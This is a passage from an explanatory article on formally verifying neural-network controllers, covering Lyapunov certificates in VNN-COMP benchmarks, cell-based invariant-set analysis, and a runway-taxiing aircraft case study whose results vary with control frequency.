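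These times are far below the two hours Yang and colleagues reported, but the networks and hardware may differ. Yang and colleagues chose plain mixed-integer solving because more advanced verifiers did worse on small networks. The 2026 results weaken that argument, although α,β-CROWN can itself use mixed-integer solving on small networks. The six violated certificates are probably the uncorrected ones, since each task supplies one network of each kind.

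Only two tools proved anything on lsnc_relu. One comes from the team that designed the benchmark, so its success alone would be weak evidence about verifiers in general. The other, Vibecheck, comes from a group at Stony Brook University, which wrote it in two months with an AI coding assistant. The gap between these two tools and the rest is much wider on lsnc_relu than on cersyve, even though its network is smaller, so parameter counts are a poor guide to how hard a certificate is to verify.

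The 68 proofs do not prove that the quadrotor is stable, because the random rings may leave gaps in the region and the neighbourhood of the resting point still needs a separate argument. The 12 violations do not show that it is unstable either, since the quadrotor may still settle from a state where the function does not decrease.

The plant in lsnc_relu is also an approximation. The quadrotor's equations contain sines and cosines, so the proposers trained a small ReLU network to imitate them, leaving ReLUs as the only nonlinear functions in the query. To extend a proof to the equations themselves, someone would have to bound the network's approximation error and show that the certificate still holds despite it.

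### Dividing the state space into cells

An invariant set can also be computed instead of guessed. The method divides the state space into finitely many cells and, for each cell, works out which cells the system could be in one step later. This gives a graph with an arrow from each cell to its possible successors. The method then marks the unsafe cells, marks every cell with an arrow into a marked one, and keeps doing this until no new cells are marked. The search always ends because the number of cells is finite. The unmarked cells have no path to an unsafe one, so together they form an invariant set, and a system that starts in it stays safe for all time.

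For Example B, we can divide the range from −1 to 1 into four cells of width 0.5. The cell from 0.5 to 1 leads only to the cell from 0 to 0.5, which leads only to itself, and the negative side mirrors this. So |x| ≤ 0.5 from the first step onwards. We can't prove a tighter bound from this graph, because it treats all states within a cell alike. With 2,000 cells of width 0.001, we can prove that |x| ≤ 0.001 from step ten onwards, if each shared edge belongs to the cell nearer 0.

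If the controller acts ten times as often, one step multiplies the state by 0.95. With four cells, the cell from 0.5 to 1 then maps onto the range from 0.475 to 0.95, which overlaps the cell itself. The graph therefore gains an arrow from this cell to itself and no longer proves that every run leaves the cell, although every real run does so within 14 steps. Computing 14 steps at a time before mapping the result back to cells would remove the arrow.

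ArjomandBigdeli and colleagues encountered this effect in an aircraft that taxis along a runway at 5 metres per second. A network uses pictures from a camera on the wing to estimate the aircraft's distance p from the centre line and its heading error θ, and the steering angle is set to −0.74p − 0.44θ using these estimates. No formula describes all the pictures a camera might take, so a second network is trained to imitate the camera. It takes p, θ and two numbers that represent variations in the surroundings, and produces an 8-by-16-pixel greyscale image. Together, the two networks form one ReLU network with four inputs.

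An earlier study by Sydney Katz and others had verified this system with one control step per second. ArjomandBigdeli and colleagues used the same 128 by 128 grid of 16,384 cells and varied the control frequency. They also handled a controller that acts continuously by fitting a linear formula to the network's output in each cell and adding a margin for the error. This removes the network from the equations, so CORA can compute where the aircraft goes.

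| Control steps per second | Cells from which the aircraft stays on the runway |
|---|---|
| 1 | 90% |
| 2 | 89% |
| 10 | 76% |
| 100 | 0% |
| continuous | 84% |
| continuous, margins 10% wider | 83% |

At 100 steps per second, the aircraft barely moves within a step. The graph therefore contains paths where the aircraft drifts sideways from cell to cell while its heading stays in the same cell, uncorrected, until it leaves the runway. The drop to 0% comes from the analysis and isn't evidence of a bad controller. Continuous control probably avoids the problem because an arrow in the graph can then cover more time.

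They also checked whether the aircraft turns towards the centre line. When it started within 10 metres and 10 degrees of the line and the controller acted once per second, the set of possible cells shrank to a small area around the centre and stopped changing after 20 seconds. The set also converged under continuous control, from starts within 9 metres, but diverged at the higher fixed frequencies.

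All of this holds only if the margins are wide enough. ArjomandBigdeli and colleagues estimated them by comparing the linear formulas with the network's outputs, then used two verifiers, α,β-CROWN and nnenum, to try to prove them. For about 80% of the cells, neither tool reached a result. Most α,β-CROWN queries timed out, even with a 12-hour limit, and nnenum mostly crashed. In the remaining cells, the tools proved most of the margins but refuted a few, finding outputs about 5% beyond the allowed limit, so the last row of the table uses wider margins. The figures for continuous control are therefore strong evidence, but most of the margins behind them remain unproved.

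They suspected the form of the queries was the cause. Each query requires the output to stay close to a linear function of the input, but the tools accepted only conditions on the output. They worked around this by adding connections that carry the inputs straight through to the output layer.

Sixty queries from this study later became the VNN-COMP benchmark LinearizeNN, with a time limit of about 15 minutes each. Ladner and colleagues report that in 2026 nine tools settled all 60, with 59 proofs and one violation. One of the tools, SobolBox, relies on sampling and does not claim that its proofs are sound, but the other eight include α,β-CROWN and nnenum. Current tools may therefore be able to finish the 2024 proof. However, 60 queries are a tiny part of the full 16,384, which could take up to 171 days on one machine at 15 minutes each.

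Adding state variables would be a greater problem than slow queries. At 128 divisions per variable, a six-variable system like the quadrotor has more than four trillion cells. A Lyapunov function for the quadrotor can cover the same space with one small network, if someone can find it.
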